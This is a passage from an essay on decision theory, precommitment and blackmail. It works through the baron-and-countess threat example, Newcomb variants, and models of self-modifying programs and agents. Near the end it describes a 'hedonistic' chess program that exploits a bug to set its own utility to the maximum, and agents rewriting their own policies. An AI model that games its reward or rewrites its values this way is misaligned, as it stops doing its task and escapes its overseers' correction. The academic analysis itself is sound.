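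The calm baron has more reason to care whether the man who exists after the change will still be him. With a 5% chance of refusal, being certain to reveal was worth 4.5 to him on average. Suppose the rest of his life is worth 20 to him if he stays as he is, so that the vengeful man's life would be worth 24.5 if he cared about it as much as his own. If he gives it only a fraction w of that concern, he should make the change only if 24.5w is more than 20, which means w must exceed about 0.82. Parfit didn't offer this formula, and he admitted that his view would need to explain when a person's concern falls off too steeply. But by this arithmetic, someone who doubts that he will survive a change can have reason to refuse it even when it would bring a better outcome.

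If the baron felt about his good nature as the young Russian felt about his ideals, w would be close to zero and no gain to the vengeful man would tempt him to change. He could still have other reasons to change. Kavka's defender corrupts himself to save millions of other people, which is just as good a reason even if he regards the corrupted man as a stranger.

Parfit thought that a person deserves less punishment for a crime if he is now only weakly connected to the person who committed it. He imagined a man of ninety, a rightful winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thought this man might no longer deserve punishment. He compared a criminal's later self to a sane accomplice, whose guilt depends on how far he was involved. He also thought that if reductionism is true, one could defend either the more extreme claim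 that nobody ever deserves punishment or its denial.

*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) uses "agent" for the moral question and "person" for the metaphysical one. Someone could then be the same person as the man who made the threat without being the same agent for purposes of responsibility. The calm baron would still be to blame. If we treat the vengeful man as someone else, the calm one has done much the same as if he had handed the evidence to his brother, knowing what the brother would do. He is to blame for both the change and the exposure if we treat them as one agent. The vengeful man is harder to excuse than the old prizewinner, because only days have passed and he remembers everything.

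The last question is who may call off the threat. Suppose the calm baron asks a friend to restrain him if the countess refuses, and then makes himself vengeful. She refuses, and the vengeful baron tells the friend to stand aside. He is angry but competent, so by Dworkin's rule his present wishes override his earlier ones, just as the general's second order replaces the first. But if the friend believes he made his promise to the calm man, who is now gone, he may think, like the Russian's wife, that nobody can release him. He also has a reason to hold firm that doesn't depend on identity, because restraining the baron spares both him and the countess a loss of 100. However, if the countess had known about the friend beforehand, she would have had no reason to fear the baron's anger.

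## 2004 to 2022: binding as a defence of standard decision theory

A baron who can bind himself collects 10 from the countess, while one who can't gets nothing, even if the two want the same things and reason equally well. The fault could lie in the theories of choice on which the unbound baron should back down, or he could simply lack a useful ability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argued for the second explanation in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, published in *Mind* in 2004. They meant binding in the strict sense, in a form that the agent cannot revoke. Their main example involves neither a threat nor a change of heart.

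### An apple in infinitely many pieces

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In a later version with numbers, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, and she loses 10 if she has to leave the Garden. The second offer comes 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so the series is over within a minute.

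Eve gains 0.5 by taking the first piece, whatever she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she stays in the Garden whether or not she takes this one, and if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave in any case. The same reasoning favours taking every other piece. If she follows it each time, she eats the whole apple and loses the Garden, which leaves her at 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and more than 0.999 if she had stopped after ten.

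If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could reject this reasoning. It shows that adding the first piece would improve any selection that lacks it, but it doesn't show that taking every piece is a good selection. If there were finitely many selections, one would be best, and it would include every piece worth adding. Here there is no best selection, because she can always improve a finite one by adding another piece. She should take some large finite number of pieces.

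When she decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on how far her present choice controls her later ones. If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, but is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if she always believes her present choice has no influence on the later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to lose the Garden. Resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because the next piece will still be worth taking when she gets there.

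To make this easier to accept, they replaced Eve with an infinite row of advisors, each shut in a cubicle and responsible for one piece. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so if he has Eve's interests at heart, he should tell her to take piece 37. He may think the others are much like him, so that his refusal would be evidence that they are refusing too. An evidential decision theorist would count that as a reason to refuse, but the three philosophers don't, because they are causal decision theorists.

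Binding has to be perfect to save Eve. If she still had a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. The if-then plans that psychologists study only make a response more likely, so they would not save her, though they may help someone who faces only a few decisions.

A second example has only two decisions. A lottery secretly fixes the values of tickets A and B so that, whatever either ticket is worth, the other is worth more on average. (This is possible because the prizes have no upper limit.) If A is worth $4, for example, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, which averages about $4.57. The player learns A's value and may pay a cent to have B's value minus A's added to her bank account. She then forgets A's value, learns B's, and may pay another cent to have A's value minus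 B's added. Paying looks profitable both times, but the two amounts cancel, so if she pays twice she loses two cents. A player who could bind herself would commit to paying neither time.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of Eve's choices is rational but the series is not. They argue that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so a standard of rationality for whole series of choices could not motivate anyone to act. In their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

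### What binding is worth in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem raises the same issue without any infinities. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, people disposed to take one box average $990,000 and people disposed to take both average $11,000. A causal decision theorist who hears about the problem before the predictor makes its forecast can gain $979,000 on average by binding herself to take one box, and she should be willing to pay up to that amount to do so. She can reach this conclusion by causal reasoning alone, because binding herself now will help to cause the forecast. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability r, binding gains her 1,000,000 × (2r − 1) − 1,000 dollars on average, which is positive whenever r is above 0.5005.

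Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a causal decision theorist calculates that binding herself to take only one box would cost her $1,000. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, she never had a chance to bind herself in time.

### Meacham's objection

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) turned the defence of Eve into a general rule, which he called the Binding Principle. Under this principle, if a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. The defence's three proponents confirmed to him that they meant this.

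Meacham treated the ability to bind oneself as a set of extra options. At each point, the agent can choose an act that takes her directly to the outcome that some strategy would have led to. The model doesn't specify how she does this, so it covers tying herself up with a rope as well as changing herself. He didn't treat binding as extra willpower, meaning that she always carries out what she plans, because an agent who follows decision theory at every step would do no better with it. She couldn't carry out a plan that departed from the theory and still be following it.

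He then showed that the principle has consequences its proponents might not welcome. Evidential theorists often ask why causal theorists, if they are rational, leave Newcomb's problem with so little money. Causal theorists have replied with cases in which evidential theorists also do badly. One, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Because the agent can already see whether the million is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so even evidential decision theory tells her to take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so she gets only $1,000.

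In another, from Arntzenius, the Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox, with a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If told she will win, the evidential theorist prefers the Red Sox because she would win $2 rather than $1. If told she will lose, she still prefers them because she would lose $1 rather than $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. The causal theorist ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees, and can expect to win $7.

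If the Binding Principle is true, neither case counts against evidential decision theory, because an evidential theorist who can bind herself will commit to taking one box before she sees the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before she hears the prediction. But binding can't help a causal theorist whose predictor made its forecast before she was born, so the objection that she ends up poorer still stands. Using the principle to defend causal decision theory in the apple case therefore deprives causal theorists of one of their best replies in another dispute.

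The principle would also answer a different complaint against causal decision theory. In a story Reed Richter adapted from Gibbard and Harper, Death has already written down the city where he will meet a certain man, based on a very reliable forecast. The man is in the desert, an hour from both Damascus and Aleppo, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, five hours away. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns towards Damascus. Then he becomes more confident that Death is in Damascus and turns back. He wastes four hours this way before the approach of nightfall forces him to settle on a city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city at once and spend those hours in a tavern.

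Meacham rejected the principle because it resembled an earlier defence of causal decision theory. Some of the theory's supporters had pointed out that an agent who can choose by tossing a coin that Death can't foresee will avoid this sort of instability and survive half the time. Meacham replied that an agent with such a coin faces a different problem from an agent without one, and that the theory still gives bad advice to the agent without one. In the same way, an Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacked, and the fact that she would do well doesn't justify what the theory tells the original Eve to do. Omniscience would help Eve too, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

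He accepted a weaker principle, that if no theory could keep an unbound agent out of trouble, it would be unfair to blame any one theory for failing to. This wouldn't protect causal or evidential decision theory, though, because some rules do keep such agents out of trouble.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

The rule Meacham constructed to prove this, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It ranks whole strategies, where a strategy assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, values and options the agent might have. The value of a strategy S is

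V(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum is over possible worlds w, where iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w and ic(w : S) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be evidential or causal, which gives two versions of the rule. She finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she need not have made a plan beforehand.

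"Initial" might mean the beliefs the agent had at the beginning of her life. Meacham thought this arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason to favour her first beliefs over her last. He preferred the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentioned a third possibility, the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation. The agent can still act on what she has since learned, because the strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, but she doesn't use that evidence to choose between strategies.

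What the baron should do after a refusal depends on the standpoint from which he judges. If he judges from his position after the refusal, he keeps quiet, because that gives him 0 and exposing her gives him −100. Suppose instead that he judges from his initial beliefs, and that these, applied to what he knew when he made the demand, give the same 5% chance of a refusal as before. The strategy of revealing then averages 4.5, compared with 0 for keeping quiet, so the cohesive rule requires him to expose her, even if he never bound himself and never thought about it before.

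The formula uses the agent's initial utilities, so a baron who has since come to want revenge would still have to choose by the values he had when he was calm. Meacham offered a second formula that uses the agent's present utilities and her present estimate of what her initial beliefs might have been. Under that formula, the vengeful baron can follow his new desire. An agent who has changed what she wants therefore has to choose between the two formulas before she can apply the rule.

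Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He answered that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility now, the question assumes the standard theory is correct. If it means following the cohesive rule, she is doing what is reasonable by her current beliefs. He thought we should accept the rule to the extent that its advice is intuitively right. That test gives mixed results. In the apple case, the rule allows but doesn't require Eve to stop at some point, and the man in the desert heads straight for a city. But the evidential version requires an agent to leave $1,000 behind when she can see that both boxes are full. The rule can also give dangerous advice to people who don't follow it reliably. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably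 drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule requires her to go. By the same reasoning, it would require Ulysses to listen to the Sirens without the ropes.

Meacham claimed that these rules also escape the complaint that their followers end up poorer, but that seems true only of the evidential version. By his own argument, a causal theorist gains nothing by binding herself if the predictor acted before she was born, so if she follows a rule that copies what she would have bound herself to do, she will still take both boxes.

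One can also defend causal decision theory without binding, by denying that a bad result from a series of choices is a fault in the rule. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, argues this about one of his examples. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

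| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

She trusts the predictor, so when she has to bet, she bets that it was right. But whatever the predictor expected, each plan that includes this bet does worse than the plan with the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet. Ahmed thinks this undermines the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that it leaves the agent better off whatever the predictor did. The post replies that she never controls both choices at once. When she picks her boxes, she should treat her later bet like another person's act, and when she bets, she can no longer change her boxes. Similarly, two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by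 staying silent, but neither could have brought that about alone.

### Spohn on deciding early

If the decision came early enough, a causal theorist might not need a separate act of binding. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal theorists should take one box for this reason, after defending two-boxing for decades. He thinks the usual causal picture of Newcomb's problem includes the act, the prediction and the money, but omits the decision that causes the act. Spohn adds the decision and supposes that it also causes the prediction, because the predictor detects the agent's state of mind. Deciding to take one box then causes the million to be in the box and causes the agent to take only that box, although the act of taking it still has no effect on the past.

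He applies the same account to Kavka's toxin puzzle. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day, so the best decision is to drink.

Spohn insists that this is still causal decision theory, and he illustrates the point with two cases about smoking. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, because abstaining won't remove the gene. If instead the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn treats an act's correlation with something else as relevant only when the agent's own decision or desire is the common cause of both.

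The argument depends on a demanding idea of what it means to have decided. For Spohn, deciding includes refusing to reconsider, and anyone who expects to decide again about the same act hasn't yet decided. This makes an early decision very close to binding. His diagrams show what such a decision would be worth, but Kavka and Levy doubted that a clear-headed agent could make one.

Newcomb's problem adds a further difficulty because the agent may first hear of it when she is already in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that being rational may have committed her to taking one box all along, and that she discovers this commitment when she deliberates. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes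 that she should take one box, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

### Executing a plan without deciding

In a 2022 blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows about the problem in time should bind herself to take one box. But he points out that she then becomes something like an automaton. When she reaches the boxes, she executes the plan without weighing her information and goals, so she takes one box without having decided to take it. Schwarz can therefore say that a rational agent may end up with one box even though nobody can rationally decide to take one.

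This would let a causal theorist explain what the bound baron does without approving of it as a choice. If he reveals because he can no longer do anything else, it makes no sense to ask whether revealing was the rational decision. The account fits a baron who has made himself act without thinking, but not one who has only come to want revenge, since he still decides, with different desires.

Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent would need the capacity to bind herself. He had already defended the parallel view that such an agent would need the capacity to choose at random, which Meacham considered clearly false. But he objects to binding oneself in advance to take one box in any Newcomb problem that might come up, a proposal he attributes to Spohn. Cohesive decision theory and functional decision theory generalize the idea, so that the agent deliberately picks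 the acts of those who do well. The idea's appeal rests on the assumption that a disposition to take one box makes a difference only in Newcomb's problem, where it pays. Schwarz invented a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which the disposition costs the agent a million.

The boxes and the options are the same as before, but a demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, because the demon's decision doesn't depend on what they do in it. With a perfect predictor and a perfect demon, the payoffs are as follows:

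| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the two problems were equally likely, people disposed to take both boxes in the original would get $500 more on average. Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other. He concludes that we can't say which disposition is better without more information about the world.

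In April 2023, a commenter on the post replied that such demons are rare. People constantly judge each other's character and decide whom to trust with money or power, so someone who can be trusted not to take advantage benefits in much the same way as a one-boxer. The reply is plausible for promises, although according to another comment, ordinary life may not resemble Newcomb's problem so closely, because real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another. The reply is less convincing for threats. A man known for carrying out his threats may collect from some victims, but other people will refuse to do business with him or marry into his family, and each refusal puts him in something like Newcomb's Revenge.

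This matters for Greene, who wants to judge theories of choice by how well the people who use them do. He denies that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, since it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. He similarly criticises the claim that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself. Taking each piece is the most effective choice available to her, but the case is designed so that these choices together lead to disaster. He thinks someone who cares only about the effects of single acts should accept the disaster and has no puzzle to solve, while someone who thinks the disaster counts against a theory should compare the effects of theories.

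Greene's comparison favours taking one box in both the ordinary and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. It doesn't favour giving up cigarettes when a gene causes both smoking and cancer, because neither the smoker's choice nor her theory of choice affects whether she has the gene. He considers a comparison fair only if the rewards don't depend on which theory an agent follows. Newcomb's Revenge seems to meet this condition as well as the original does, since the demon considers only what a person would do. Which theory is better then depends on how often its users will meet each kind of problem. For the baron, that means comparing what he collects from people who fear him with what he loses from people who stay away.

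## 2010: whether precommitting changes a strategy or only reveals it

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong made it possible to ask more precisely what changes in a man who binds himself. His post, *The Blackmail Equation*, treats the baron and the countess as programs that can read each other. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the model at a small workshop on decision theory. Commenters argued about whether a program can precommit at all if its code already settles everything it will do.

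### Four tactics and two programs

Armstrong named all four of the baron's strategies and called them "tactics". The table adds the countess's best reply to each under the usual payoffs, with the baron's result listed first.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Refuse | (−100, −100) |
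| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | (10, −10) |

The countess has to predict the baron, who has to predict her, so each program might go on simulating the other forever. The baron's program avoids this by assuming that the countess already expects whichever tactic it is considering, so it only has to work out how she would reply.

Armstrong later added outlines of both programs to the post. The baron's program takes the countess's code and checks whether she would treat his behaviour as a fixed fact. If she would, it runs her program four times, giving it a different tactic as fact each time, and picks the tactic that turns out best for him. The countess's program takes the baron's code and a fact about the world. If the fact doesn't settle his tactic, she runs his program until it produces one. She then takes his tactic as given and compares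 paying with refusing.

Suppose she receives a demand and knows nothing else about his tactic. Her program runs his, and his runs hers four times. Each of those four runs is given a tactic at the start, so it ends quickly without running his program again. His program chooses blackmail, because 10 is more than 0 or −100. She correctly predicts this, compares −10 with −100, and pays, as he predicted.

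Backward induction gave the opposite result because the baron chose an act after she refused, when his options were worth 0 and −100. Armstrong's baron instead compares whole tactics. His program never reconsiders the tactic it picks, so binding is built into the program.

One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed away almost all the difficult parts of the problem, since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do. That is a fair description of the model. Armstrong said the baron needs, among other things, the ability to precommit to a tactic and a countess who finds his precommitment plausible. In the version with programs, the two exchange source code, which meets the second requirement because she doesn't have to take his word. But it doesn't give him the ability to precommit. If his code ended with an instruction to choose the better act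 once she had moved, she would read that instruction and refuse.

### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky called the baron's advantage a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron has it if he can try out different tactics in his calculations while she treats the one he chooses as a fact she can't influence, and if he is right that she will do so. His tactics can depend on what she does, whereas she can only pay or refuse.

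Armstrong noted that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. The agent has to accept the predictor's policy for filling the box as given and can't respond with a conditional policy of his own, such as taking both boxes if the predictor uses that policy and one box if it doesn't.

Two agents can't have this advantage over each other. Each would have to be right that the other treats his choice as fixed, even though both were adjusting their choices to each other. A third party could have it over the baron, though. Armstrong imagined the countess's brother, an archduke, who threatens to shoot the baron if he adopts blackmail or blabbermouth but allows the other two tactics. A commenter replied that the archduke doesn't need this advantage. He only has to make exposure unacceptable to the baron and let the baron and the countess know it. The countess will then refuse, because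 she knows the baron won't reveal anything. In this version, the archduke is an ordinary commitment device that works against the baron.

Armstrong acknowledged that his programs are incomplete. They don't do well against opponents in general, and they may never finish running. If two copies of the countess's program played each other, for example, each would run the other to predict its action, and neither would finish.

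Another reader doubted that the baron's advantage comes from knowledge. If he and the countess know each other's code, the reader argued, she can lose only because her way of deciding is defective. This seems right, since both predicted perfectly when the programs ran. If her program refused whatever he did, his four trial runs would give 0 for anti-blackmail and not-a-word, and −100 for blabbermouth and blackmail. He would then choose a tactic that keeps him silent after a refusal.

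Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments. He said that Armstrong had misunderstood him, and that only a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. She could instead decide not to pay regardless of what the baron did. He thought the most likely solution was for rational agents to respond to offers but not to threats. According to another comment, nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this.

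Yudkowsky also objected that the workshop had not concluded that a countess in the weaker position must stay there. Armstrong answered that she must, because if she can stop treating the baron's choice as fixed, she was never really treating it as fixed. The longest argument in the comments was about whether the same reasoning applies to the baron, who may already have been a blackmailer if he can turn himself into one.

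### An argument about what a decision changes

The argument began when someone asked what would stop the countess from having precommitted never to pay. One commenter replied that whoever precommits first wins. Another answered that there is no "first", because a program's source code commits it to certain actions from the start. On this fixed-code view, a program can't change what it will do by precommitting. It can only signal the strategy it already has, so that others can respond to it.

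A commenter called FAWS disagreed, arguing that precommitting means deciding not to change your mind later, in a way that you will stick to, and has nothing to do with signalling. FAWS accepted that having made such a decision is a fact about your strategy, but added that "this particular strategy would not have been your strategy before making that decision".

FAWS gave the example of someone considering a strategy that requires a drastic act in certain circumstances. He would lose his nerve if the circumstances arose before he had committed himself, but would go through with the act if they arose five minutes later, after he had committed. The fixed-code commenter restated this with clock times. The person is not carrying out the strategy at 10:00, decides on it at 10:30, and carries it out at 11:00. FAWS agreed with this restatement. The fixed-code commenter had taken FAWS to be making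 the stranger claim that at 10:00 there was no fact about what the person would do at 11:00, and that the decision created this fact.

The fixed-code commenter also raised counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which the agent may not have decided anything in advance. Any commitment to pay must then be a passive feature of his strategy.

Someone else proposed that precommitting means becoming aware that your source code will certainly do a particular thing. Nobody knows all of his own code, and even someone who did might not have worked out everything it would do. On this account, timing matters even if the code never changes. The baron can't make the threat until he has calculated that he would carry it out after a refusal.

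The strongest disagreement came from a commenter who argued that a program can change its source code in the ordinary way, by editing the text, recompiling it, and loading and running the new version. The commenter said the baron could do this and destroy every copy of the old version, and added, "Once he does so he is a different agent." The fixed-code commenter replied that the original code is the interesting one because it describes the strategy, and that any new code matters only as evidence about the original. The two were describing different programs on the same machine, the one it started with and the one it was now running.

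The commenter who insisted on rewriting suspected that both sides would predict the same outcomes when particular agents met. If so, they agreed about what the baron would do but disagreed about what to call his strategy.

### A wide and a narrow sense of "strategy"

We can separate the two claims by writing the process out. Call the baron's original program c₁, and the program that is installed at step t c_t. It receives the history h_t, which records everything that has happened so far, including the time and what the countess has done. It then produces both an act and the program to install for the next step:

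c_t(h_t) = (a_t, c_{t+1})

At most steps the program leaves itself unchanged, so c_{t+1} = c_t. The original program and the first inputs determine the first act and the second program. The second program and the next inputs determine the second act and the third program, and so on. So for any sequence of inputs, the original program determines every later rewrite and act.

This gives two meanings to "the strategy the baron had at the start":

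- **Wide sense:** what he will do in each situation, given any rewrites his original program will have made by then.
- **Narrow sense:** what his original program would do in each situation if it were still installed.

Suppose the baron makes his demand at 10:00, and the countess has until 11:00 to answer. His original program is calm and always chooses whichever act is better for him at the time. At 10:30, if she hasn't answered, it concludes that she will read his code, and it installs a vengeful program that stays silent if she pays and reveals the secret if she refuses.

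| What happens | Wide strategy | Narrow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses at 10:15 | Silent | Silent |
| She refuses at 11:00 | Reveal | Silent |
| She pays at 11:00 | Silent | Silent |

Both sides of the argument were right, but they were using "strategy" in different senses. At 10:00, revealing after a refusal at 11:00 was already part of his strategy in the wide sense but not in the narrow sense. If a power cut had prevented the rewrite, the calm program would still have been running at 11:00 and would have stayed silent.

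The table also shows why the fixed-code commenter could easily accept FAWS's example. Someone who backs out at 10:15 but goes through with it at 11:00 may be following one wide strategy that requires both. The wide strategy doesn't show that the baron would have acted differently at 11:00 without the rewrite. Whether he has become a different agent depends on whether we identify him with the program now installed or with the whole process that his original program started.

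In the LessWrong wiki entry's terms, an agent's wide strategy includes its effective precommitments, which are the things it was always going to do. A formal precommitment, such as rewriting its source code, replaces the program that defined its narrow strategy.

Both senses cover situations that never arise. If the countess reads the vengeful program and pays, she never refuses at 11:00, but her program still has to determine what the baron would do if she refused. The wiki entry suggests that when a predicted situation may be impossible, we can think of an agent as committing to a response to an input that represents the situation. The countess can run the baron's program with "she refused" as an input even if she is certain to pay.

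The wide claim holds only if the rewrites come from the program and its inputs. In a model of self-modifying agents by Ring and Orseau, the agent's code is part of its environment, and the environment can read and write that code. If an enemy breaks in and edits the baron's code, his later behaviour no longer follows from c₁ and the ordinary inputs. We could count the break-in as one more input, but then even what the enemy makes the baron do would be part of his original strategy.

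The same thing happens with Parfit's young Russian. If twenty years of experience count as inputs, then his attempt to keep the land in middle age may have been part of his strategy when he signed it away, but he would hardly have called it his plan. A strategy in the wide sense is what an agent will do, given what it is like and what happens to it, whether or not the agent approves. So to say that the vengeful baron is carrying out the calm one's strategy, we need a further reason to think the calm one intended it. In the baron's case we have one, because the calm program installed the vengeful one to get the money.

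The fixed-code commenter recognized that if all rational decisions consist of implicit precommitments, calling something a precommitment conveys very little information. The commenter therefore thought the word misleading for rational agents but granted that it is useful for humans.

Armstrong's claim about the countess is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose her original program accepts the baron's tactic as fixed but, as soon as it receives a threat, replaces itself with one that always refuses. In the narrow sense, she was in the weaker position and got out of it, while in the wide sense she was never in it. A baron who checked only how her original program treats a tactic would wrongly conclude that he could blackmail her.

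### When rewriting oneself gains nothing

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues gave a general mathematical model of this kind of process. At each step, their agent chooses an act in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. It then receives a percept, whatever it observes in response. If the agent doesn't want to change, it names the policy it is already using.

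The model uses names because the agent can't have every possible policy available. A policy has to specify which policy to install in each situation. If every policy were available, there would be more ways to specify this than there are policies, which is a contradiction. If the names are computer programs, some policies have no program. A 2010 comment on *The Blackmail Equation* used the same kind of counting argument to show that a player can't have an arbitrary table of responses to every possible opponent's program.

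Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy maps the whole history to an action, so an agent whose habits change with experience may be following the same policy throughout. Someone in the 2010 thread had suggested instead that the baron's source code changes, in a sense, whenever he learns anything.

Everitt and colleagues define two ways to forecast what an agent will do. A "realistic" forecast follows the agent's wide strategy and assumes that each action comes from the policy installed at the time. An "ignorant" forecast follows the agent's narrow strategy and assumes that every action comes from the initial policy.

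Their main theorem concerns an agent that uses the realistic forecast and judges the future by the utility function it has now. This agent values an action a_t after a history h_t at

Q₁(h_t, a_t) = E[u₁ + γ · V₁(next history, if π_{t+1} takes over)]

Here u₁ is the original utility function, which gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, π_{t+1} is the policy that the action installs, and V₁ is the expected value, by u₁, of everything that follows. The theorem says that if the initial policy π₁ is optimal by this standard, then after every history the agent actually reaches,

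Q₁(h_t, π_t(h_t)) = Q₁(h_t, π₁(h_t))

The agent's next action is exactly as good, by its original values, as the action its initial policy would have chosen, whatever policy it has installed by then. This holds for any sequence of percepts, but only along the course of action the agent actually takes. A later policy may specify terrible actions for situations the agent's own choices will never lead to.

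The theorem assumes that modifications have no positive or negative value in themselves, and that the chance of each percept depends only on acts in the world and earlier percepts, not on which policy the agent has installed. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption about percepts "mainly a technical assumption" and consider it reasonable if the environment has no access to the agent's internals. The agent must also give every percept a nonzero probability and know what each modification would do.

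The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy in use has chosen well so far, and is about to install a successor that would choose badly after some percept. It could install the initial policy instead, which would do at least as well after every other percept and better after that one. Since that percept has some chance of arriving, the bad successor has a lower expected value, so an optimal policy won't install it. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas this theorem covers every optimal policy.

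The baron's case shows how much depends on the assumption about percepts. In the model, he makes his demand and installs either the calm program or the vengeful one. The percept is the countess's payment or refusal, and the installed program then responds. We can ignore discounting and leave the payoffs on their usual scale without affecting the comparison.

| | Chance that she pays | Calm program | Vengeful program |
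|---|---|---|---|
| She can't see his code | 30% with either program | 3 | −67 |
| She reads his code | 1% if calm, 95% if vengeful | 0.1 | 4.5 |

If she can't see his code, the vengeful program gets him no extra payments and loses him 100 whenever she refuses, so he stays calm, as the theorem predicts. If she reads his code, installing the vengeful program is better for him. But when she refuses anyway, which happens 5% of the time, he gets −100 instead of the 0 he would have got with the calm program, so the theorem's equation fails. The proof fails at the step that replaces the successor with the initial policy without changing the probability of each percept. Here, restoring the calm program would reduce the chance of payment from 95% to 1%.

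The theorem therefore leaves out the kind of precommitment Schelling described, which works by changing what another person does. It also leaves out Strotz's reason for binding oneself, because the agent discounts at a constant rate and never disagrees with its earlier plans. An agent with neither reason has nothing to gain from becoming someone who will act against its present values.

The agent can also change its utility function, as the baron does if he nurses his pride. If it judges the future by its present utility function, as in the theorem, this is just another way of choosing a successor, since its later desires matter only for their effect on what it does. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future moment by the desires it will have at the time. In their example, a hedonistic chess program finds a bug that lets it set its utility to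 the maximum in every situation. It does so and then has no reason to win. A baron who reasoned this way would not threaten anyone, since he could make himself delighted with whatever happened. He has a reason to become vengeful for money only if he judges the change by what he wants before making it.

### What the countess responds to

The two senses of "strategy" matter to the countess because she might base her prediction on either one, for example if the baron has already installed the vengeful program.

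| What she relies on | What she expects after a refusal | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program now installed | He reveals | Pays | (10, −10) |
| The original program, run forward through the rewrite | He reveals | Pays | (10, −10) |
| The original program, as if it were still installed | He stays silent | Refuses | (−100, −100) |

If she knows the original code and the inputs it has received, she can work out the rewrite for herself. She makes a mistake only if she treats his narrow strategy as his wide one. A baron who can read her code will foresee this mistake. If he does so in time, the mistake protects her, because he gains nothing by becoming vengeful if she will treat him as calm.

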